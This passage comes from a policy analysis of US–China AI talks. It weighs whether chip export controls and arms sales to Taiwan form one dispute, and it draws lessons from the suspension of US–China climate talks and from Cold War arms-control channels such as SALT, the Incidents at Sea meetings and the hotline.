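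- On 22 July, after TSMC had added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, Zhang Han accused the DPP of hollowing out Taiwan's economy for political gain. 钛媒体's *台积电将在美国亚利桑那州加码投资1000亿美元，国台办：受害的不仅是产业未来* carried the remarks.
- On 28 October Chen said the real danger to the chip supply chain came from those who suppress mainland technology companies and try to contain China, in Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026).
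- On 4 November Zhu Fenglian said that attempts to "contain and blockade" China would fail. She was responding to Taipei's planned export controls, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026).
- On 2 December Zhu was asked about TSMC's reported plan to spend $22.6 billion on a plant in Texas. She called the DPP a pawn in an American strategy of using Taiwan to contain China, and a cash machine for reviving American manufacturing, as the state broadcaster's CCTV News reported.

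Commentators in state media use similar language. Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (10 June 2026) quoted an unnamed mainland expert, who warned that the DPP was offering the chip industry as a "certificate of loyalty" and risked turning Taiwan into a "hollowed-out island". This was not an official statement, but Zhang and Zhu later made the same charge.

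None of these statements mentions arms sales. Zhu came closest to describing a single policy of containment when she said Washington was using Taiwan against China, but she was talking about factories. Xi Jinping's four red lines of 2024 also listed Taiwan separately from China's right to development, which would cover chip controls. The claim that chip controls and arms sales form one policy is therefore a reasonable inference from Chinese statements, but officials have usually criticized the two separately.

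Beijing complains that Taiwan sends too much of its chip industry to the United States and sells too few chips to the mainland. These complaints are consistent if one regards the industry as China's, as Beijing does. They also seem aimed mainly at Taiwanese voters, who were choosing local governments in November and might worry about losing jobs. The Taiwan Affairs Office does not negotiate with Washington, so its briefings are weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators demand.

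The charge that Taipei is giving TSMC away is exaggerated so far. TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in the United States, but Global Times itself reported that Taiwan's government had approved $44 billion by July, about a sixth of that. TSMC's market share was growing, and it had just begun to earn money from its newest chips, the 2-nanometre ones, which it first produced in Taiwan.

### Taipei's and Washington's answers

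Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, answered the fear of losing the industry in an article for the magazine Foreign Affairs on 3 November. Lin called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner rather than a competitor and argued that the United States could not beat China in AI without it, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). The State Department welcomed TSMC's extra $100 billion investment in Arizona and said that such ties created American jobs and supported US leadership in technologies "critical to our national security".

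Lin and Zhu both described Taiwan's chips as helping the United States compete with China, which Lin was promoting and Zhu disapproved of. Taipei has its own reason to tie chips to its security, since Americans who think they need TSMC may be more willing to arm and defend the island.

Washington's better reply to the charge that its arms sales to Taiwan and its chip controls are a single policy is that the arms sales came first. The Taiwan Relations Act has required it to make arms available to the island since 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded and more than four decades before the first broad chip controls. The two policies have also moved in opposite directions. In December 2025 Trump loosened the controls while approving a record arms sale, and by November 2026 he was doing the reverse. This looks more like two policies under different pressures than a single plan to contain China,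 though a single plan could include some inconsistency.

The dispute over Taiwan's status still affects cooperation on chips. The US initiative Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 to secure chip supplies, has 25 signatories. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but is only a "Non-Signatory Participant", probably because the US has no official relations with it.

### How the negotiators handle them

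Chinese negotiators have mostly raised chips and Taiwan separately. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the commerce ministry deal with export controls in the trade talks, while Xi and the foreign and defence ministries press Washington on Taiwan. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, published by Xinhua, Xi discusses trade, AI safety and Taiwan separately. He asks both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade but does not mention chips, although Ng notes that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was still unresolved.

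Beijing has also kept the two disputes separate in its responses. It kept the trade truce in place after the December 2025 arms sale to Taiwan. In September 2026 it reportedly offered to help with Iran in exchange for a halt to arms sales, but there is no report that it has offered to accept chip controls in exchange for fewer weapons, or to accept arms sales in exchange for looser chip controls. Its suspension of nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 is a partial exception, because it blamed other American actions as well as arms sales.

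Negotiators could still link the two disputes in a deal. In *Arms, chips and communiqués*, Manoj Joshi of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, suggests that Trump might use the arms package to win concessions on trade and technology, and that Beijing might use those subjects to delay the package. The article also mentions reports that Trump wanted to postpone the package until 2028 or 2029. Such a deal would not make the two disputes one, just as Beijing's offer on Iran did not make Iran part of the Taiwan question.

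### Whether moving the factories lowers the stakes

Some Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield", meaning that Washington would defend the island to keep its chips and Beijing would hesitate to attack because it needs them too. American policy may be weakening both incentives. Chip plants in Arizona reduce what the United States would lose in a war over Taiwan, and US export rules on Huawei already deny China many of the chips that a war would cut off.

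Moving production could also make a crisis less dangerous. An American president who could get enough chips from Arizona would be under less pressure to act quickly if China blockaded Taiwan, which would leave more time for diplomacy. But Beijing might be more tempted to try a blockade if it thought the president would not act at all.

Either effect would take years. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the AI boom has made Taiwan more important to the United States and has probably added to American worries about relying on it. Taiwan's exports to the United States rose by 78 per cent in 2025, to $198 billion. Even the trade deal provides for continued large imports of chips from Taiwan, through a duty-free quota for companies with new American plants. Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a US–China war over the island could cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its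 first year. That was the most extreme of five scenarios, and not all of the loss would come from chips.

In *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, Sheng (2025), a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, wrote that Trump's tariffs and demands for payment might strain chip ties between Taiwan and the United States and push TSMC towards China's larger market. The 2026 deal suggests that the pressure has so far had the opposite effect.

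Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips, so moving the factories elsewhere would not end that dispute. The chip dispute would also outlast a settlement of Taiwan's status, because Washington would still want to limit China's computing power and could still restrict its access to American chip designs and tools. If China gained control of TSMC's plants, Washington would probably tighten those restrictions.

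### What this means for the AI talks

If chips and Taiwan were one dispute, an arms sale could disrupt negotiations on chips and AI together. Putting the AI dialogue under the trade talks would then protect it less than Beijing's record of sparing trade talks suggests. A "chips for safety" deal would also be less useful, since it would leave Beijing's grievance over arms sales unresolved. And Taipei could unintentionally endanger the talks by enforcing its own export rules.

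If chips and Taiwan are separate disputes that Beijing only presents as one, Washington could ease or tighten chip controls without expecting Beijing's position on arms sales to Taiwan to change. Officials could also keep discussing AI accidents while both disputes continued. The main danger would be Washington approving a large arms sale and a strict new chip rule in the same month. Beijing could then cite both, and Chinese officials who wanted to keep talking would find it harder to argue that relations were improving.

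The evidence so far suggests that chips and Taiwan are two disputes that overlap in one company. Beijing's reaction to Taiwan's planned export rules will be a useful test. In November it criticised Taipei for considering them, but Xi still met Trump 15 days later. The case for a single dispute would be much stronger if Beijing suspended talks with Washington once the rules took effect, or if it responded to the next arms sale by restricting rare earths or walking out of the trade talks. The demands that He's team makes in private would be better evidence, particularly if they tied arms sales to concessions on chips, but neither government publishes them.

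## What climate diplomacy shows about shared dangers

The US–China climate talks are the closest precedent for talks on AI risk. Climate change endangers both countries, neither can deal with it alone, and American officials tried to keep it separate from their other disputes with Beijing. Beijing still suspended the talks over Taiwan in August 2022. The two governments took 15 months to fully revive them, and official cooperation lapsed again after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

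### The stand-alone issue and the oasis

Joe Biden brought the United States back to climate diplomacy in 2021. *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* describes the preceding period under Trump as a four-year hiatus. In his first week, Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to "find a way to compartmentalize", according to a transcript from the White House (2021). He said the two countries produced about 45 per cent of the world's emissions. He also said Washington would never drop its other complaints, such as theft of intellectual property, in exchange for progress on climate. He was reassuring Americans who feared he would go easy on China, but he was also telling Beijing to expect no concessions on other issues in return for cooperating on climate.

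Beijing rejected the idea the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian said that cooperation in particular areas was unlike "flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021).

The United States kept trying to separate climate from its disputes with China. In July 2021 Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told lawmakers that climate and human rights were "things we distinguish, and we can separate out", CNN (2021) reported. On 1 September China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry by video link that Washington wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy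 for Climate John Kerry* (2021), does not mention Taiwan. Wang complained that Washington treated China as a rival in general.

Shi's South China Morning Post column *Climate crisis* argued that Beijing saw climate as part of a grand bargain. Kerry had authority to negotiate only on climate, which left him in an almost impossible position. The Lowy Institute's *Washington risks unsustainable climate policy* also warned that treating climate as a separate issue underestimated how much sovereignty mattered to China.

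Yet ten weeks after Wang's warning, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the two governments issued the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021). They planned a working group that would meet regularly and a meeting on methane in the first half of 2022. China also said it would write a national plan to cut methane, a potent greenhouse gas. Beijing was evidently willing to cooperate on climate even though relations were still poor.

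### The suspension and the slow return

Suspending bilateral climate talks was the last of the eight countermeasures Beijing listed after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Kerry said the suspension "punishes the world, particularly the developing world", E&E News reported. The Chinese embassy replied that Washington had ignored clear warnings and "cannot represent the whole world", according to China Daily. It added that China would stay in the multilateral climate talks. On 31 August Beijing said Washington had to dispel the "negative influence" of the visit before bilateral talks could resume, according to The Business Standard's *US must dispel Pelosi's 'negative influence' before climate talks*.

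Daily Maverick (2023) reported that the visit ended plans for a retreat, the working group and other joint work. But the working group was still only a plan nine months after Glasgow, so it had produced no results for Beijing to give up.

| Step | Date | Days since the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing suspends the talks | 5 August 2022 | 0 |
| The envoys begin informal meetings at the UN conference in Egypt | About 6 November 2022 | 93 |
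| Biden and Xi agree in Bali to resume | 14 November 2022 | 101 |
| Kerry begins talks in Beijing | 16 July 2023 | 345 |
| The two governments publish the Sunnylands statement | 14 November 2023 | 466 |

Beijing had asked Washington to undo the damage over Taiwan, but in Bali it accepted verbal assurances instead. Biden said that US policy on Taiwan had not changed and objected to China's "increasingly aggressive actions" towards the island, according to the White House. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), the account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi Jinping called Taiwan "the first red line" and that Biden said he would not use Taiwan to contain China. It also records an agreement to work together for the success of the UN climate conference then under way in Egypt. Five days later China's climate envoy, Xie Zhenhua, said that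 formal talks had resumed and would include face-to-face meetings, according to Agence France-Presse's *China's climate envoy praises 'constructive' US talks* (2022).

The talks made no visible progress over the next eight months, according to Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), whose *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China* treats Kerry's July 2023 trip to Beijing as the official restart. The balloon affair of early 2023 also held up the talks, according to *US and China Need More Time to Break New Ground*, so Taiwan was only part of the reason for the delay.

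Kerry told reporters he had come to "unstick what has been stuck since almost last August", VOA (2023) reported. The State Department had announced aims that The Diplomat's *With Kerry in Beijing, China Signals It Will Go Its Own Way* (2023) called "suitably modest". Kerry discussed coal, methane and renewable power with Xie but left without an agreement. That same week, Xi told a conference that China alone would decide how fast it cut emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 27 July 2023* (2023). The secretary of state and the treasury secretary had visited before Kerry, so climate talks were recovering along with the rest of the relationship, not ahead of it.

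The envoys met again in November at Sunnylands, an estate in California. Kerry and Xie (2023), in *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis*, committed the two governments to:

- put the working group planned in Glasgow into operation, under the two envoys
- start technical cooperation on methane immediately
- include all greenhouse gases in their national targets for 2035
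- aim for at least five large carbon capture projects each by 2030.

The United States and China published the Sunnylands Statement on climate a day before the Woodside summit, where Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks. Xi had agreed to reopen climate talks a year earlier, but they produced nothing substantial until the two countries were about to restore the military talks too.

### What kept running meanwhile

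Kerry and Xie had known each other for about 25 years, and Xie said in Egypt that they had kept talking privately during the suspension, according to the Taipei Times. It is unclear how often they spoke. *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* (Bearak and Friedman, 2022) described the brief meetings in Egypt as the first small breakthrough since August. Kerry said there had been "some informal talks" but no formal negotiations. Their friendship probably made it easier to start again, and by September 2023 they were holding video calls every two weeks. But neither man could negotiate until his president allowed it, and an arrangement that depended on two diplomats in their seventies, one of whom had a stroke in 2023, was not going to last.

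Local governments also cooperated on climate. California signed a climate memorandum with China's economic planning agency in 2013. In *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*, Wang and Bland call cooperation with California "a consistent success" that can bypass deadlock between the national governments. Governor Gavin Newsom met Xi in 2023 and secured a declaration to extend that cooperation. California can exchange advice on carbon markets or electric buses, but it cannot make commitments for the US government.

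Beijing had suspended only official talks, so academics and other private experts could carry on without their governments. But the working group was supposed to bring such experts together with officials, so it had to wait.

Some delays had causes other than the suspension. China promised a methane plan in Glasgow but did not publish it until November 2023, and the plan set no reduction targets. The Taipei Times attributes the delay to China's agriculture and energy ministries, which were worried about rice fields and coal mines.

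### A failure of insulation or a short interruption

Mazzocco thinks insulating climate talks from other disputes is unlikely to work, because China has "explicitly resisted" it. When Kerry visited in July 2023, Wang again told him that climate cooperation could not be separated from the wider relationship. Before the suspension, the Asia Society had also found that Kerry was far from separating climate from other disputes. Joanna Lewis, a Georgetown University specialist, told the Taipei Times that climate had been the one area where the two countries could always find common ground, until broader tensions spilled into it.

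Wang and Bland emphasize the recovery more. They count three decades of cooperation, beginning with a joint environmental forum in 1997, and argue that agreements and working groups give officials a way to resume it after a crisis. The envoys could build the 2023 statement on commitments made in 2021. They also used some of the statement's language in the main agreement at the 2023 UN conference in Dubai.

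These writers largely agree on the facts. Wang and Bland also concede that it has become harder to isolate climate from other disputes. If insulation means that talks continue whatever happens over Taiwan, it failed its first serious test. The shared danger did seem to help the talks restart, since Beijing agreed to reopen them after 101 days even though the United States had made no concession. A similar break in AI talks would leave officials unable to discuss an accident for three months, and they would do little useful work for a year. That delay might be tolerable for research on safety testing, but it would make an incident channel useless, because such a channel matters most in the first hours.

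### American politics did more damage

The revived climate talks continued in 2024 through disputes that stopped other talks, though there was no visit like Pelosi's that year. Beijing put off nuclear arms control talks in July, citing arms sales to Taiwan, but about seven weeks later Kerry's successor, John Podesta, went to China to convene the climate working group. His Chinese counterpart, Liu Zhenmin, had visited the United States in May, the month of President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in Taipei.

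The US–China climate working group appears not to have met since January 2025, when Trump, on his first day back in office, ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement for the second time. In November 2026 Washington sent no official delegation to the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, though governors and members of Congress went. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that they were encouraged by the Democrats' gains in the congressional elections and promised that the country would return to the Paris agreement "with humility". During the conference, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and, by Russia's account, agreed to produce more oil and gas (CBS News, *Trump, Xi and Putin sit down for a rare 3-way meeting*, 2026).

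Trump had also stopped the talks in 2017, according to Responsible Statecraft's *What if the US and China really cooperated on climate change?* His two breaks add up to almost six years so far, compared with 466 days for the one that began over Taiwan. This comparison slightly understates Beijing's role, because Beijing cannot suspend talks that Washington has already abandoned. Washington did want to talk during Biden's four years, and the 466-day break took up nearly a third of that time. Taiwan was therefore the main cause of sudden interruptions, but whether the talks took place at all depended on who was president.

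The American reversals also weakened the talks while they were under way. Wang and Bland write that Chinese negotiators brought up Trump's first withdrawal when Kerry visited in 2021 and 2023, and the Asia Society says Beijing seriously doubted that any American climate promise would last. Chinese officials have similar reasons to doubt American promises on AI. Washington's interest in the subject has also come and gone since 2024, and a president who does not believe in a shared danger has little reason to protect talks about it.

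### How far AI resembles climate

Climate and AI differ in ways that affect how well talks on each would withstand another Taiwan crisis. The last column of the table is a judgement, since Beijing has not yet faced such a crisis during AI talks.

| | Climate | AI | Effect on AI talks in a Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Decades | Possibly minutes | Less exposed |
| Military use | Very little | Extensive, including around Taiwan | Much more exposed |
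| Commercial rivalry | Solar panels and other clean technology | Chips and models | Slightly more exposed |
| Verification | Fairly easy to measure from outside | Very difficult | Could go either way |
| Institutions | UN treaty, yearly conferences, a scientific panel | Newer and weaker | More exposed |
| Public pressure | Strong, especially from poorer countries | Less organised | Slightly more exposed |

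The best reason to expect Beijing to treat AI differently is that an accident could happen during even a three-month break in the talks meant to contain it. A gap that long in climate talks made no measurable difference to the temperature, so Beijing could protest with almost no downside. Chinese leaders would have to take the risk of an AI accident more seriously, particularly with both armed forces on alert.

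**Military use** has the opposite effect, and probably a stronger one, because both sides would use AI in a war over Taiwan, while a plan to cut methane has no military use. Talks about criminal misuse of AI are closer to the climate case.

Commercial rivalry limited climate talks but didn't stop them. Mazzocco says worries about supply chains and competition had ruled out joint research on clean energy technology by 2023, though it had once been fruitful. Washington also had tariffs on Chinese solar panels. The envoys could still discuss methane and exchange experience of running power grids. AI talks may survive in a similarly narrow form, but chips matter more to military power than solar panels do, and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American limits on AI chips among the main threats to the improvement in relations.

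Governments can estimate each other's emissions from satellites and energy statistics even when their officials are not speaking, but they have no comparable way to find out why a foreign AI system failed. This difficulty of verification makes AI talks more valuable and gives both sides a reason to continue them. But it also means that promises about AI depend heavily on trust, which would be scarce in a crisis over Taiwan.

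The climate institutions gave the two countries a way to talk in November 2022. Kerry and Xie were both going to Egypt anyway, so neither had to ask for a meeting, and they could talk in a side room before their presidents had agreed to anything. China Focus points out that AI has no equivalent of the UN's climate science panel, though private researchers fill some of the gap. UN talks also have a drawback for Washington. By staying in them in 2022, Beijing could suspend bilateral talks and still present itself as a responsible power. It could do the same with AI, since it already wants the United Nations to take the lead.

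**Public pressure** did not prevent the suspension of climate talks in 2022, although protecting the environment is popular in China and wins the country goodwill abroad. Climate-vulnerable countries form a strong bloc at UN conferences, and they had good reason to complain when the two largest emitters stopped talking. No similar bloc presses the two governments to keep discussing AI, so Beijing would lose even less by walking out.

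The AI talks have two advantages over the climate talks that are unrelated to the technology. First, in 2021 Washington was plainly the one asking for climate cooperation, which made it convenient for Beijing to withhold. Wang spoke to Kerry at Kerry's request and told him that the ball was in the American court. On AI, Xi was also asking for cooperation by September 2026. Second, climate had its own envoys and channel, which Beijing could close without disturbing anything it needed. The AI talks now share a channel with the trade talks, although Beijing could still drop AI from the agenda and keep discussing tariffs.

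## What Cold War arms control shows about regional crises

US–Soviet arms control talks are a closer comparison for AI talks than climate talks are, because AI talks involve weapons and climate talks had almost nothing to do with them. The arms control talks continued, with interruptions, through wars in Vietnam, the Horn of Africa and Afghanistan.

### What Nixon and Kissinger meant by linkage

In February 1969, about two weeks after taking office, Richard Nixon explained his idea of linkage in a letter to his secretaries of defence and state, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. Nixon wrote that the previous administration had tried to "insulate" agreements with Moscow from conflicts elsewhere. He thought this might suit cultural or scientific exchanges but not the most important issues, because the two powers could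 not cooperate in one place for long while confronting each other in another. He feared that Moscow would use arms talks "as a safety valve on intransigence elsewhere".

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. He said political disputes had caused many dangerous incidents in the past 20 years, while he could hardly think of one caused by the balance of arms. He thought an arms agreement that ignored those disputes might make them safer to pursue without making them less likely. Nixon therefore wanted enough political movement to show good faith, though not a settlement of every dispute. When the press reported that he had made political progress a condition of arms talks, he denied it to congressional leaders.

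In practice, linkage mostly affected timing. According to Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin* (1969), Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin remarked that Washington had offered arms talks only after opening discussions on the Middle East and Vietnam.

Moscow could also use linkage. In 1969 Nixon told Dobrynin that a summit would have to wait for progress on other issues. By the spring of 1970 Nixon wanted a summit to quieten antiwar protests, and Dobrynin began raising issues of his own. Kissinger later wrote that the Soviets "were playing our game of 1969", according to the State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985). Linkage therefore worked best for whichever side was less eager to meet, which fits Brian Hart's explanation of Beijing's suspensions.

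### The Moscow summit of May 1972

Nixon was due in Moscow on 22 May 1972 to sign the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). That spring North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union supplied, launched a major offensive in the South. On 8 May Nixon announced that American forces would mine Haiphong's harbour and resume bombing the Hanoi and Haiphong area.

Nixon and Kissinger had expected Moscow to cancel the summit in response, and they considered cancelling first to avoid the humiliation. Treasury Secretary John Connally talked them out of it. In *White House Years*, Time's extract from Kissinger's memoirs, Connally argues that they should let the Soviets face the dilemma, since Moscow might not cancel at all.

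Moscow went ahead with the summit, though Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, told Nixon that this had not been easy. The two sides signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing parts of their offensive arsenals, together known as SALT I. They also signed an agreement on preventing naval incidents.

It is unclear how close Brezhnev came to cancelling the summit. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who helped prepare it and later defected, wrote that the leaders never seriously considered cancelling. The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972), written while Nixon was still in Moscow, inferred a real struggle that peaked around 15 May. Brezhnev had also staked his prestige on treaties with West Germany, and his position improved when the West German parliament passed them on 17 May. Two days later the party's central committee endorsed his foreign policy and approved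 the demotion of Petro Shelest, his most outspoken critic. Shevchenko was better placed to know than the CIA, which was working from clues such as travel plans and newspaper articles, but he was not part of the inner leadership.

Historians and participants usually explain Brezhnev's decision by what he stood to lose. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, and the Soviets did not want to leave him closer to China than to them. According to Shevchenko, they also hoped SALT would reduce their military spending. They wanted the summit enough to play down American attacks on their ships. The New York Review of Books noted at the time that the first news of a Soviet freighter sunk in the April raids on Haiphong came from Washington. Beijing's mild response to the F-16 deliveries in October 2026, weeks before the Shenzhen summit, was a much smaller example of the same restraint.

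### The yearly naval meetings

American and Soviet naval officers negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement almost entirely by themselves. It committed the two countries to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, usually three to five days ahead, to report incidents through their naval attachés and to meet every year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents fell substantially over the first decade.

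The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 tested the agreement. The next annual meeting was due in Moscow on 12 May 1980. In April, the Americans complained of eight incidents involving the USS Harlan County, which they had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the meeting or moving it to Vienna.

Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, credits Pentagon legal adviser M. J. Cifrino with saving the annual meeting by pointing out that Moscow could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation. The meeting was also the proper place to complain about the Harlan County.

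After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans went to Moscow but refused the lavish entertainment. Their hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded. The visiting Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they were taken to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia.

Cutting the hospitality let Washington show its disapproval while keeping the channel open. The meetings also produced results. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped", and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

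The Soviets cancelled their 1985 annual talks with the U.S. on safety at sea after the Pentagon announced it would curtail the social sessions. They gave no formal explanation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, and both governments said they would try to find another date. The Incidents at Sea agreement outlived the Soviet Union, and the American and Russian navies were still holding the annual talks in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

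### SALT II

The second SALT treaty was harder to negotiate. While Jimmy Carter's officials were working on it, Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia fight Somalia over the Ogaden desert. Brzezinski (1978) reports in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the US military chiefs wanted to postpone separate talks with Moscow on naval forces in the Indian Ocean. Most officials preferred to go ahead and use the talks to deliver "a stiff message" about the war.

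Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski disagreed more sharply over SALT. Vance argued that an arms agreement mattered far more than Soviet activity in Africa, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XVII, Part 1*. Brzezinski thought Moscow would grow bolder if it faced no consequences. In a memorandum that March, he urged President Carter to keep saying that "we are not imposing linkages but the Soviets are creating them". He also warned that the Soviet intervention would strengthen the American right and make SALT harder to negotiate. Carter wrote on the memorandum, "I'm concerned, but we mustn't overreact."

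The best contemporary case against linkage is *Linking SALT to Ethiopia or Unlinking It from Detente?*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in April 1978. It argued that threatening a treaty both sides needed was not credible. Kissinger had tried in 1976 to trade progress on SALT for a Cuban withdrawal from Angola, and admitted afterwards that he "had no bargaining cards". Linkage could also be self-fulfilling, because a president who warned that Soviet conduct would lose votes in the Senate gave senators a reason to withhold them. The paper suggested presenting SALT as a business arrangement that did not imply relations were improving.

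The same issue reprinted an article by Georgi Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States. Arbatov pointed out that the two powers had begun to improve relations in the middle of the Vietnam War. He argued that if they had waited for every political crisis to end, they would still have been on the brink of a cold war.

Carter kept negotiating with the Soviet Union over SALT II, though one delay was indirectly connected with Taiwan. In December 1978 he announced that the United States would recognise Beijing, and hopes for a mid-January summit with Brezhnev fell through, according to Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected*. The two leaders signed the treaty in June 1979.

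On 3 January 1980, about a week after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the SALT II arms control treaty, and the Senate never approved it. Carter still thought the treaty served American security but considered a debate "inappropriate at this time" (White House, 1980).

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was the immediate reason the United States never ratified SALT II, but the treaty was already weak. The National Security Archive's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* says it was in danger in the Senate by the time Carter signed it. The archive traces the mistrust back to 1977, when Carter pressed Moscow on human rights and proposed deep cuts that set aside what Brezhnev had already agreed with Nixon and Ford. Brzezinski put more weight on Africa, remarking that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden." Woodroofe's *Buried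 in the Sands of the Ogaden* starts from that remark and treats the war there as a turning point in superpower relations.

The SALT II limits lasted long after the treaty had any chance of Senate approval. Carter and Brezhnev each said he would observe them if the other did, and Ronald Reagan continued the arrangement although he accused Moscow of violations. He abandoned it in May 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, about five months earlier.

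### The 1983 walkout and the hotline

On 23 November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in Geneva on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The final meeting lasted 25 minutes, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. West Germany's parliament had just approved the deployment of new American missiles, and Moscow had threatened to leave the talks if parliament did so. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that the Soviet leaders then had to carry out their threat or lose credibility. A Soviet statement in a University of Maryland archive accuses Washington of using the talks "as a screen" while it prepared to deploy the missiles.

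The stoppage spread to other subjects within weeks. By mid-December the talks on long-range missiles and on conventional forces in Europe had adjourned with no date to resume, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology*. In January the two sides agreed to resume the conventional forces talks in March, but the talks on long-range missiles remained suspended for a year. The American negotiator recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that his Soviet counterpart refused to return until they had resolved the dispute over shorter-range missiles.

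The two sides were quarrelling over the same weapons they were negotiating about, so this was not a regional crisis. For the AI talks, American chip controls are a closer equivalent than Taiwan.

Yet the two governments were negotiating improvements to their hotline during the same months. According to PNND, a network of legislators who favour nuclear disarmament, people had proposed such a link since 1954, but the governments agreed on one only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. They signed the agreement in June 1963. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the line to prevent Moscow from misunderstanding the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

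In 1984 the hotline was still a teleprinter that ran at 66 words a minute. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* described the talks on replacing it as one of the few remaining areas of Soviet–American contact. That July, less than eight months after the walkout, the two governments agreed to add equipment that could transmit maps and pictures. Reagan called this "a modest but positive step" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1984).

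| Trigger | Channel | Outcome | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Hotline | Signed eight months later | Both governments had been badly frightened |
| Mining of Haiphong, May 1972 | Moscow summit and SALT I | Went ahead two weeks later | Moscow feared closer US–China ties and wanted limits on missiles |
| Soviet and Cuban forces in Ethiopia, 1977–78 | SALT II talks | Continued, but with less trust | Carter did not want to overreact |
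| Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | SALT II treaty | Never ratified, but both sides largely kept its limits until 1986 | The Senate would not have approved it |
| Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | Incidents at Sea meetings | Met in May 1980 without the usual entertainment | The meeting was the best place to complain |
| US missiles in Western Europe, November 1983 | Nuclear missile talks | Stopped for about a year | Moscow had to carry out its threat |
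| US missiles in Western Europe, November 1983 | Talks on improving the hotline | Agreement in July 1984 | Both sides wanted faster messages in a crisis |

### Why the narrow channels lasted

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan offers the clearest comparison, because it ended SALT II's chances of ratification but barely disturbed the naval meetings. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and few senators wanted to vote for an agreement with Moscow that winter, whereas the naval officers needed only permission to travel. Their meetings also attracted little attention, and ship captains soon noticed when the other side behaved better.

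The need for legislative approval does not fully explain which talks were disrupted. Congress also had to approve SALT I, and did. The missile talks of 1983 stopped before there was any treaty to approve, and the naval meetings did not take place on schedule in 1985. The narrow channels also achieved less, since they made accidents less likely but did not lead either country to give up any missiles.

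The AI incident channel looks more like the hotline than like SALT II, and it should not need a Senate vote. But that is little reassurance, because Beijing has not behaved as Moscow did. With no legislature involved, Beijing cancelled the US–China maritime safety meetings, which closely resemble the Incidents at Sea talks, in August 2022 and did not agree to resume them for 15 months.

One likely reason is geography. Soviet and American ships followed each other around much of the world, so both navies wanted rules. American ships and aircraft operate near China far more often than Chinese ones operate near the United States, and Beijing would prefer them to stay away. It may therefore see rules that make these patrols safer as a favour to Washington. A second difference is that the Americans went to Moscow in 1980 partly to express their anger, whereas Beijing expressed its anger in 2022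 by not attending meetings.

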